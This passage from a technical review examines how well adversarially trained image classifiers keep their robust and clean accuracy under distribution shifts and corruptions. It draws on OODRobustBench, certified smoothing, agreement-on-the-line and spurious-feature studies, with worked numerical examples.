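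A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that pictures have 3,072 pixel values spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, and that an attacker may change each by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If a picture's class depends on whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, the attack succeeds only on the roughly 6% of pictures where that value is within 0.031 of 0.5. If the class depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5, a bound proved by Ding and colleagues implies that the attack succeeds on at least 92% of pictures. The average of so many values is nearly always close to 0.5, and the attacker can move it by the full 0.031. Without an attack, a perfect classifier makes no errors in either case.

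Ding and colleagues could not fully explain their results on real images. One possible explanation was that pixel values at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves an attacker far fewer possible changes to a saturated image. When they let attacks go beyond the valid pixel range, robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so they rejected this explanation.

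Their next candidate explanation was the distance between images of different classes, which tends to be larger in the versions that are easier to defend. They rescaled variants of MNIST until these distances matched. At one matched distance, robust accuracy was 91.3% on a smoothed version of MNIST, 94.6% on the rescaled original, and 98.6% on a version with only two pixel values. Distance may contribute to these differences, but it cannot fully explain them.

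Training on low-contrast images may not prevent all of the 32-point fall that Li and colleagues measured under reduced contrast. In these experiments, level 1 saturation also reduced contrast, and robust accuracy fell by 10 points even though the network had trained on the greyer images. The two alterations are not identical, so the 10 points cannot be subtracted from the 32.

### Certified robustness under corruptions

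Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, whereas certified defences prove that no change below a certain size can alter a prediction. The most scalable kind is randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If p_A is the probability of that class under noise, p_B the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the prediction is certain to stay the same for any change with an ℓ2 length below:

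r = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In an invented example with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is about 0.64. If fog lowers the network's confidence and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, r falls to about 0.26. The prediction is still correct and the proof still holds, but the proof now covers only much smaller changes to the input.

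Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how much this guarantee shrinks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They compared three training methods for smoothed models by averaging r over the test set, counting it as zero for misclassified images. All three did much worse on fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast than on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. In the worst cases, the average radius was 54% lower at the highest corruption severity than on the original images. This is a relative fall, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentage-point losses of Li and colleagues.

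Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to spatial frequency. Fog changes a picture gradually across the image (low frequency), while noise changes it from pixel to pixel (high frequency). All three training methods add Gaussian noise to the training images, which prepares a network much better for high-frequency changes than for low-frequency ones. To check whether the pattern held beyond one set of corruptions, the team added a single spatial frequency at a time to the test images. The average radius was always below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies, and much larger for high ones.

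They argue that the foggy and low-contrast images are not too difficult in themselves, because robust models without certificates still classify them accurately. But images are easier to classify correctly without an attack. Once the corrupted images are attacked, ordinary adversarially trained models show a similar pattern, and their robust accuracy falls by an average of 30 points under fog and 9 under Gaussian noise. So certified defences are not the only ones with this weakness, and training with Gaussian noise is probably not its only cause.

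A certificate can also cover the shift itself. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) randomly vary a picture's colour, hue, or brightness and saturation before classifying it. They prove a limit on how much accuracy can fall if the average size of such changes across the test set stays within a chosen bound. The proof works only for shifts that a known formula describes, which would exclude the change from photographs to drawings in CIFAR-10-R.

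## How well robust accuracy on familiar data predicts robust accuracy on shifted data

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in OODRobustBench, a linear fit on in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy explains 99% of the variation in the dataset-shift score. ID robust accuracy is a less reliable guide for noise, for several ImageNet shifts, and for choosing between models with similar ID scores.

### Trend lines in clean accuracy

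Researchers first studied the linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy using the clean accuracy of ordinary models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between the two on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite and wildlife images, and on a synthetic pose-estimation task. The correlation held across architectures, training settings, training set sizes and training durations. It was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

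Miller and his co-authors apply the probit transformation to both accuracies before fitting their lines. It replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. A rise from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.13, while a rise from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.36.

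A straight line on this scale is curved when plotted in percentages. Suppose a shift lowers every model's transformed accuracy by 0.5. A model with 50% ID accuracy falls to 30.9%, one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%, and one with 97.7% falls to 93.3%. The losses are 19, 15 and 4 percentage points, although all three models lie on one straight line after the transformation.

Li and colleagues fit their lines to untransformed percentages. For robust accuracy this probably makes little difference, because most of their models score between 20% and 70% on the original images. In that range the probit scale is nearly linear, with each ten points of accuracy spanning 0.25 to 0.32 units. The choice of scale would matter much more if a line were extended towards 100%.

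Miller and colleagues also offer a candidate theory of the trend, based on normally distributed data. A simple case shows how such a theory can work. Suppose that a task has two classes and many independent input features. Feature i has an average of +μᵢ for one class and −μᵢ for the other, and every feature has the standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, then:

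clean accuracy = Φ( m / σ ), where m = Σ wᵢμᵢ

If a shift only doubles σ, the transformed accuracy of every classifier halves, so all classifiers fall on the same line, whatever their weights. If the shift adds noise to only some features, classifiers that rely on those features lose more accuracy than others. Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can then have different OOD accuracies, and the points scatter around the line.

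### The lines for robust accuracy

Adversarial training often raises robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy, so the pattern seen for clean accuracy might not have held for robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues had found a positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on three shifted versions of it, but they tested only 39 models. Li and colleagues fitted lines relating robust accuracy on the original data to robust accuracy on each shift, and to the averages over natural variants and over corruptions. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the lines for the averages fit very closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the natural variants (slope 0.64) and 0.98 for the corruptions (slope 0.79).

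The lines for individual shifts differ much more in slope than in R². The last column of the table gives each line's prediction for a model with 60% ID robust accuracy.

| Shift | Slope | Intercept | R² | Prediction at 60% ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | −2.69 | 0.99 | 56.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.93 | −2.66 | 0.99 | 53.1 |
| Snow | 0.91 | −5.91 | 0.99 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 0.99 | 43.7 |
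| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 0.99 | 40.6 |
| CINIC | 0.61 | −2.90 | 0.99 | 33.7 |
| JPEG compression | 0.90 | −1.08 | 0.98 | 52.9 |
| Frost | 0.85 | −9.26 | 0.98 | 41.7 |
| Defocus blur | 0.90 | −6.16 | 0.97 | 47.8 |
| Fog | 0.49 | −7.40 | 0.97 | 22.0 |
| Zoom blur | 0.88 | −8.37 | 0.96 | 44.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.87 | −8.08 | 0.96 | 44.1 |
| Motion blur | 0.81 | −7.81 | 0.94 | 40.8 |
| CIFAR-10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 0.93 | 10.4 |
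| Shot noise | 0.74 | 3.37 | 0.92 | 47.8 |
| Glass blur | 0.83 | −8.23 | 0.92 | 41.6 |
| Contrast | 0.39 | −5.12 | 0.92 | 18.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 4.41 | 0.86 | 45.2 |
| Impulse noise | 0.65 | 2.66 | 0.81 | 41.7 |

Fog and Gaussian noise show why slope and R² should be considered separately. Under fog, the line fits closely, so a developer can trust its predictions, but ten more points of ID robust accuracy bring only about five more points under the shift. Under Gaussian noise, the same increase brings about seven points on average, but individual models fall further from the line.

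The fit is tighter for the average of all 15 corruptions than for most individual corruptions. A model that does unusually badly under one corruption may do unusually well under another, and these differences can offset each other in the average. For anyone concerned with a single condition, such as sensor noise, the R² for that condition is therefore more informative, and it may be well below 0.98.

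The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models give similar results, with an R² of 0.98 for the dataset-shift score. Their weakest fits are for contrast (0.87), glass blur (0.88) and CIFAR-10-R (0.89). Their fits for noise are middling, at 0.93 to 0.96, but better than those of the ℓ∞ models, so robust accuracy under noise is not always hard to predict.

### Weaker fits on ImageNet

Li and colleagues report R² values above 0.9 for most shifts. This holds for 17 of the 19 shifts for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, but only eight of the 19 for the ImageNet models. The fit again looks better for the average than for individual shifts, with an R² of 0.96 for the ImageNet dataset-shift score.

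The next table shows three of the natural variants, the four corruptions with the lowest R², and ImageNet-V2 for comparison. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models and is 1 if the order is the same on both tests.

| ImageNet shift | Slope | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ObjectNet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
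| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Fog | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Impulse noise | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Pixelation | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.023 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

ImageNet-A has the lowest R², but almost every model has near-zero robust accuracy on it. The fitted line, y = 0.023x − 0.74, predicts almost exactly 0% for a model with 32% ID robust accuracy and 0.6% for the best model, which has 59.8%. On the 5,000 images tested, 0.6% is about 30 images, so chance differences on a few images can noticeably change how a model compares with the others. Scores also cannot fall below zero, which bends the trend at the lower end.

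Fog and contrast have the same floor, which may explain why their rank correlations are so much higher than their R² values. Of two ImageNet models, the more robust one nearly always does better in fog, but a straight line fits the size of the difference poorly. With a slope of 0.12, though, ten more points of ID robust accuracy correspond to about one more point in fog.

### Choosing between models

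The R² of 0.99 describes a group of models whose ID robust accuracies span some 50 points. It is less informative for choosing a model, because people usually compare a few strong candidates that are only a few points apart.

The main results of Li and colleagues include 20 published CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models. In 178 of the 190 possible pairs, the model with the higher ID robust accuracy also has the higher score under dataset shift. Most of the 12 exceptions involve small differences. For example, five models with ID scores from 66.0% to 67.7% score between 42.3% and 42.7% on shifted images, and the two with the highest ID scores have the two lowest scores under shift.

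The table below lists a few exceptions that matter more, by training method, and compares their results with the line for the dataset-shift score, y = 0.715x − 5.23.

| Model | ID robust accuracy (%) | Line's prediction (%) | Robust accuracy under dataset shift (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DyART | 64.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | −1.4 |
| PORT | 62.7 | 39.6 | 40.7 | +1.1 |
| HAT | 60.9 | 38.3 | 35.1 | −3.2 |
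| AWP | 60.1 | 37.7 | 38.2 | +0.5 |
| RST | 59.8 | 37.5 | 36.7 | −0.8 |
| MART | 56.7 | 35.3 | 35.5 | +0.2 |

AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights as well as its training images. It is 0.8 points behind HAT on the original images but 3.1 points ahead on shifted images, because HAT's accuracy drops sharply under noise. Even MART, which trails HAT by 4.2 points on the original images, is slightly ahead of it on the shifted ones.

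Excluding HAT, every model in the main results lies within 1.5 points of the line, and no two models more than about two points apart on the original images swap ranks under shift. For CIFAR-10, an ID lead of three points or more is therefore good evidence of a lead under average dataset shift, but a one-point lead is not. Testing the leading candidates under shift is still worthwhile, because HAT's ID scores show no sign of its problem there.

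Predicting which of two ImageNet models will be more robust under shift requires a larger difference in their in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy. The vision transformer ViT-B has 48.3% robust accuracy on ID data and 20.4% under dataset shift. XCiT-L12, another transformer, has almost the same ID robust accuracy (47.9%) but reaches only 15.8% under shift. ViT-B also beats the convolutional network ConvNeXt-S-ConvStem by about one point on shifted images, although it trails by more than four points on the original ones.

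### Which models the line is fitted to

About 300 of the 396 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models behind the trend line come from the team's own, closely related training runs. A tight fit across such similar models is good evidence that changing the architecture, batch size or weight decay moves a model along the line, but weaker evidence about new training methods. Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

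Li and colleagues tested how much the fit depends on weak models by removing those with the lowest sum of clean and robust accuracy, and separately by keeping only published models. These are some of the R² values for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 group:

| Models included | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-R | Fog | Contrast | Impulse noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
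| Sum of accuracies at least 145 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Published only | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

When only the published models are included, the fitted line for Gaussian noise explains less than half of the variation. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, the same restriction also lowers R², to 0.25 for impulse noise and 0.35 for Gaussian noise.

Li and colleagues conclude from their tests that the correlation weakens for the difficult shifts as poor models drop out, so the models that break the trend are mostly strong ones. The ℓ2 results support this for noise. For fog, contrast and CIFAR-10-R, however, removing the weak models tightened the fit for robust accuracy. The fit loosened for contrast and CIFAR-10-R only when the team's own networks were excluded, which left a small group of about 20 models.

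Part of any such drop is arithmetic. R² falls when the models become more alike, even if each lies as close to the line as before. For models with a slope b, a standard deviation σₓ in ID robust accuracy and a typical distance s from the line:

R² = b²σₓ² / (b²σₓ² + s²)

In an invented example with slope b = 0.7 and residual standard deviation s = 3 points, R² is 0.84 if the models' ID scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 0.47 if they have a standard deviation of 4. The line's typical error in predicting a model's shifted accuracy is 3 points in both cases, but the line is much less useful for ranking the models in the second.

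This arithmetic cannot explain the difference between shifts, because the same published ℓ2 models still give 0.99 on CIFAR-10.1. Noise reveals differences between good models that ordinary robust accuracy does not capture. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ results fit this reading, since the abnormal falls under noise described earlier occurred only in published models, not in the networks that Li and colleagues trained for the benchmark.

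The trend can also fail because of the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can become negative when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that carry no useful information about the class. A model may have to rely on these features to fit wrongly labelled examples, because the useful features point to the correct label. This may reduce accuracy only slightly while the nuisance features behave as they did in training, but a shift that changes many of them at once can have a large combined effect.

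Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier under these conditions. They add that shortcut features, which are easy to learn but only accidentally linked to the class, can have the same effect by crowding out useful features that are more complex. Their work concerns clean accuracy, so it does not contradict the lines for robust accuracy. But it is a reason to be cautious about applying those lines to data with many labelling errors, especially as OODRobustBench's only training sets are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

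### Why clean accuracy is a poor guide on CIFAR-10

Clean accuracy takes much less compute to measure than robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it is a poor predictor of robustness under shift. When Li and colleagues used ID clean accuracy to predict the robust accuracy of the ℓ∞ models under dataset shift, R² was 0.12, and it did not exceed 0.24 for any single shift. For the ℓ2 models, R² was 0.04.

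They attribute this to differences in how models trade clean accuracy against robustness. One network they trained with PGD has 80.4% clean accuracy on the original images and 22.2% robust accuracy on shifted ones. A published network trained with a different method has 72.7% clean accuracy but 31.8% robust accuracy on shifted images. Larger networks and more training data tend to improve both scores, while a training method that favours robustness can raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. These effects largely cancel across hundreds of models.

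The linear classifier from the start of this section can illustrate why robust accuracy is a better predictor. An attacker who may change every feature by ε can lower the weighted sum by ε times the total size of the weights:

robust accuracy = Φ( (m − εs) / σ ), where s = Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose σ = 1 and ε = 0.05. Classifier A has m = 1.5 and s = 10. Classifier B has m = 2 and s = 30, because it spreads its weight over many more features. A shift then doubles σ.

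| Classifier | ID clean accuracy (%) | ID robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.3 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
| B | 97.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

B has higher clean accuracy, but A is more robust before and after the shift. The shift halves the transformed robust accuracy of every classifier, so ID robust accuracy exactly predicts robust accuracy after the shift. Clean accuracy cannot predict it, because clean accuracy contains no information about s.

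This example also shows how two models with equal ID robust accuracy can differ in robust accuracy under a different shift. A third classifier with m = 2.5 and s = 30 matches A's ID robust accuracy of 84.1%. If a loss of contrast halves both the class averages and σ, clean accuracy stays the same, but the attacker's ε becomes twice as large relative to them. Robust accuracy then falls to 69.1% for A and 30.9% for the third classifier. Real networks are far from linear, but a similar effect could help explain why contrast has one of the looser fits on CIFAR-10.

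On ImageNet, clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy under dataset shift fairly well, with an R² of 0.75. Li and colleagues call this correlation weak, although it is several times stronger than on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet collection contains many models from a few research groups, each of which trained networks of several sizes by a similar method. Clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together in such a series. For example, one group's ResNet-50 has 65.0% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy, while its large Swin transformer has 78.9% and 59.8%. The relationship might well disappear in a collection with more varied training methods.

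### Prediction without labels

To fit a trend line, someone must label the shifted images, which can be expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to predict clean accuracy without those labels. It works in three steps:

1. For each pair of models, measure agreement, the share of images on which both predict the same class. Do this on the original test images and on the shifted images.
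2. Fit a line that predicts agreement on the shifted images from agreement on the original ones.
3. Put each model's ID accuracy into that line in place of agreement. The result is the estimate of its accuracy on the shifted images.

Suppose pairs of models that agree on 80% of the original images agree on 66% of the shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of the original images agree on 75% of the shifted ones. The line through these points is y = 0.9x − 6, so a model with 85% ID accuracy has an estimated accuracy of 70.5% under the shift, and this estimate requires labels only for the original images.

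The third step relies on Baek and colleagues' finding that when the accuracy of neural networks follows a linear trend, their agreement follows one with largely the same slope and intercept. They don't claim that this holds for every shift. An earlier result they cite makes a link between agreement and accuracy plausible. If two networks differ only in the random seed used for training, their disagreement rate closely tracks their error rate on ID data, provided that the combined predictions of such networks are well calibrated. Predictions are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often they are correct.

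Li and colleagues tested the method on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models and two shifts. Agreement between pairs of robust models on the original images predicted their agreement on the shifted images, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. They take this as a sign that the method also works for robust accuracy.

The method's estimates are right only if agreement follows a straight line with nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for robust accuracy. A high R² for agreement doesn't show that the two lines match. Under impulse noise, robust accuracy also follows its trend less closely (R² = 0.81) than agreement does, so a tester who looked only at agreement could overestimate how reliable the predictions are.

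Attacking unlabelled images is also difficult in practice, because PGD and similar attacks use the correct label to decide which way to push an image. A tester could instead push each image away from the model's own prediction, much as the TRADES attack does during training. This is the same as using the true label when the model classifies the image correctly. When the model misclassifies it, which happens more often as the shift gets worse, the attack might push the image towards the correct class.

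## What adversarial training does to ordinary accuracy on shifted data

Most images that a deployed classifier receives have not been altered by an attacker, so its clean accuracy on shifted images matters along with its robust accuracy. If in-distribution (ID) robust accuracy predicted both, one score would be enough to choose a model. RobustBench and OODRobustBench seem to disagree about whether it does.

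### Two benchmarks, two answers

Croce and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images tended to have higher clean accuracy on these shifted sets. Li and colleagues report no evident correlation between these two accuracies on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet.

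The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Croce and colleagues note that gains in robust accuracy often come with gains in clean accuracy among the published networks in RobustBench. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation in OODRobustBench to some of their own networks, which combine high clean accuracy with poor robustness. One of these networks has 39.0% robust accuracy on the original images and 62.4% clean accuracy on shifted ones. A published network with 49.9% robust accuracy reaches only 56.1% clean accuracy under the same shifts, because its clean accuracy on the original images was lower.

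The published models in OODRobustBench behave much like those in RobustBench. For the 20 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in the main results, the reported accuracies give an R² of 0.77 between in-distribution robust accuracy and clean accuracy under dataset shift.

Across the same 20 models, ID clean accuracy predicts clean accuracy under shift with an R² of 0.99, and it also correlates with ID robust accuracy (R² = 0.81). Robust accuracy seems to predict clean accuracy under shift mainly because models with higher robust accuracy tend to have higher clean accuracy. This doesn't mean robustness makes these models better on shifted images. Four of the models, listed by training method, show what happens when robust and clean accuracy diverge.

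| Model | ID robust accuracy (%) | ID clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy under dataset shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 66.2 | 88.7 | 70.6 |
| DyART | 64.7 | 93.6 | 77.2 |
| PORT | 62.7 | 87.2 | 69.2 |
| RST | 59.8 | 89.6 | 71.5 |

RST is the least robust of the four, but it has higher clean accuracy on shifted images than DDPM or PORT. The ranking in the last column matches the ranking by ID clean accuracy.

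A series of ImageNet networks from ARES-Bench, which Li and colleagues retested, follows the same pattern. From its ResNet-50 to its deeper ResNet-152, ID clean accuracy rises from 65.0% to 70.9%, ID robust accuracy from 32.0% to 43.6%, and clean accuracy on shifted images from 28.4% to 34.4%. Both networks lie 1.7 points below the line that predicts shifted clean accuracy from ID clean accuracy, so the gain under shift is about what the gain in ID clean accuracy would predict. The 11.6-point gain in robust accuracy brings no visible additional benefit.

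Anyone who wants to predict performance on shifted images without an attacker should therefore look at ID clean accuracy.

### Clean-accuracy trends under corruption

For models with standard training, ID clean accuracy does not always predict clean accuracy on shifted data well. Miller and colleagues found that it explains almost none of the variation in these models' clean accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. For the adversarially trained ℓ∞ models in OODRobustBench, R² is 0.84. Li and colleagues report that the fit is also much better for impulse and shot noise, glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

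Their explanation starts from *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022), which they cite as evidence that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. Noise greatly reduces the accuracy of models with standard training, and affects some much more than others, so two models with equal ID accuracy can have very different accuracy on noisy images. Adversarial training makes these losses smaller, which also reduces the differences between models.

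Less scatter around the trend line means a higher R². For example, if the slope is 1 and ID scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, reducing the scatter from 15 points to 2 would raise R² from about 0.07 to 0.80.

Li and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and did not test it. They also copied the R² values for standard training from Miller and colleagues, who fitted lines to probit-transformed accuracies. Li and colleagues did not use that transformation for their own lines. It is meant to straighten trends, so it probably doesn't explain an R² near zero.

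More seriously, the two values come from different collections of models that differ in more than adversarial training. Li and colleagues also found that under noise, the fit for clean accuracy weakens considerably as they remove weaker models, just as it does for robust accuracy. A cleaner test would train the same architectures with and without adversarial training and fit both sets of results on the same scale.

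Croce and colleagues find that robust models, particularly those trained in the ℓ2 norm, tend to be significantly more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though a high R² does not imply high accuracy on such images. Methods designed specifically for corruptions can be even more accurate, but they lose nearly all adversarial robustness. The table compares three networks of about the same size that Li and colleagues tested. PLAT, a method by Kireev and his co-authors, ranks near the top of RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions.

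| Training | ID clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy under dataset shift (%) | ID robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 (ℓ∞) |
| PGD, ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 | 88.7 | 71.3 | 67.7 (ℓ2) |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 (ℓ∞) |

PLAT is almost 16 points more accurate than the ℓ∞ network on shifted images, but an attacker can fool it on nearly every image. CARD-Deck, which leads the same leaderboard, has 83.5% clean accuracy under shift and 1.0% in-distribution robust accuracy. Adding these two models to the 20 published ones above would sharply weaken the correlation between robust accuracy and clean accuracy under shift.

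### Small changes between video frames

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), a larger ImageNet study, compares adversarially trained models directly with standard ones. It tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 had standard training, and 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation.

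These comparisons use two measures. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the trend line for standard models predicts from its ID accuracy. Relative robustness is its accuracy under shift minus that of the same model without adversarial training. Suppose a standard network scores 70% on ordinary images and 55% under a shift, while an adversarially trained version scores 55% and 47%. If the line predicts 40% under the shift for a model with 55% ID accuracy, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of +7 points but a relative robustness of −8, because it is more accurate under the shift than the line predicts but less accurate than the standard network.

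Adversarial training also produces positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness on two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Both tests compare accuracy on an anchor frame from each video with accuracy on the worst frame within ten frames on either side. These frames look almost the same to a person. The adversarially trained models have an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. For ResNet-50 models, however, average relative robustness is −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

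The gain in effective robustness makes sense because this test resembles an attack. It scores a model on whichever of several slightly different pictures it handles worst, although the differences come from movement in the scene, not an algorithm. Adversarial training seems to make predictions steadier under such changes. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, however, it lowers accuracy on the anchor frames so much that standard models are still more accurate even on the worst frames.

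The benefit doesn't extend to most other natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, robustness to ℓp attacks has almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the trend.

Taori and colleagues report an exception on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions. One model trained with PGD has an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it passes both tests. Its modified architecture removes noise from its internal features, which may account for part of the gain. Another model, trained with AdvProp, has an effective robustness of 7.5 points and the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%.

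### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy under some shifts by changing which parts of a picture a network uses. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes core features, which belong to the object itself, from spurious features, which only tend to occur with it. Water behind a duck is a spurious feature, and a network that relies on it may fail to recognize a duck in a field.

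Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks: a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, each trained in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms with five attack bounds per norm. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, all networks, including standard ones, keep roughly the same fraction of their ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained networks keep a smaller fraction than the standard ones. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, because corruptions distort an object and its background equally, whereas ObjectNet changes the background, rotation and viewpoint.

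The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence than it looks, since the ratio can be lower simply because a model is less accurate. In OODRobustBench, weaker models keep a smaller share of their robust accuracy under shift, even when they lie on the same trend line as stronger ones. Adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, so their ratio on ObjectNet might have been lower even if they used the same features as standard networks.

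Two further tests change the background directly. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or chosen at random. The gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Waterbirds places land birds and waterbirds on backgrounds of land or water, and 95% of the birds in its training set have the matching background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this set, then measured the accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

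| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the standard network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap than the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is consistent that ℓ2 training increases the loss of accuracy under distribution shift, and the increase can be large. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduce the accuracy of one ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. About half of the ℓ∞-trained networks lose more accuracy than standard networks do, which is little evidence of a general effect. All 56 networks in the main ImageNet group of OODRobustBench had ℓ∞ training, so the ℓ2 results may not apply to them.

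A third test adds noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compares how much accuracy falls in each case. As the bound used in ℓ2 training increases, networks become less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere. ℓ∞ training has the same effect on RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

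### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the norms with a linear model that predicts a number y from features x with weights w. If an attacker may change x by up to ε in the ℓp norm, the worst-case squared error is:

( |y − w·x| + ε · ‖w‖_q )², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the extra error the attacker can cause, which grows with the size of the weights. For an ℓ2 attacker, q is 2 and the size is the Euclidean length of w. For an ℓ∞ attacker, q is 1 and the size is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attacker therefore favours weights for which this sum is small, even if they fit the data slightly less well.

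Suppose that y equals a core feature and that, in the training data, a spurious feature always equals the core feature. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. Both choices fit the training data perfectly. Splitting the weight reduces its Euclidean length from 1 to 0.71, so an ℓ2 attacker does less damage. The weights still sum to 1, so an ℓ∞ attacker does the same damage either way. After a shift that breaks the link between the features, the model with split weights gets only half its signal from the core feature.

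Training against ℓ∞ attacks can still make a model rely on a spurious feature if that feature has a larger scale than the core feature. If the spurious feature is always twice the core feature, a weight of 0.5 on it alone gives perfect predictions and halves the sum of the weights. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference between RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. RIVAL10 has ten very different classes, so an attacker may need a large change to make a background fit the wrong class. With the 1,000 classes in Salient ImageNet-1M, a small change may be enough.

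Spurious features can also raise measured robust accuracy. In another experiment, the team tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the class. When the test images kept the same pattern, networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, and the networks differed up to four times as much in robust accuracy as in clean accuracy. Part of a model's ID robust accuracy may therefore depend on features that stop being useful when the data change.

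### When adversarial training can reduce the reliance

Adversarial changes can also push a model towards the core feature. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a two-class task with one core and one spurious feature. Each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the class or the background. The three main settings are how often the spurious feature matches the label in training, how easily the core feature separates into two groups, and how easily the spurious feature does.

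Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore use a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Use it to create adversarial versions of the training examples.
3. Train a second classifier on those examples.
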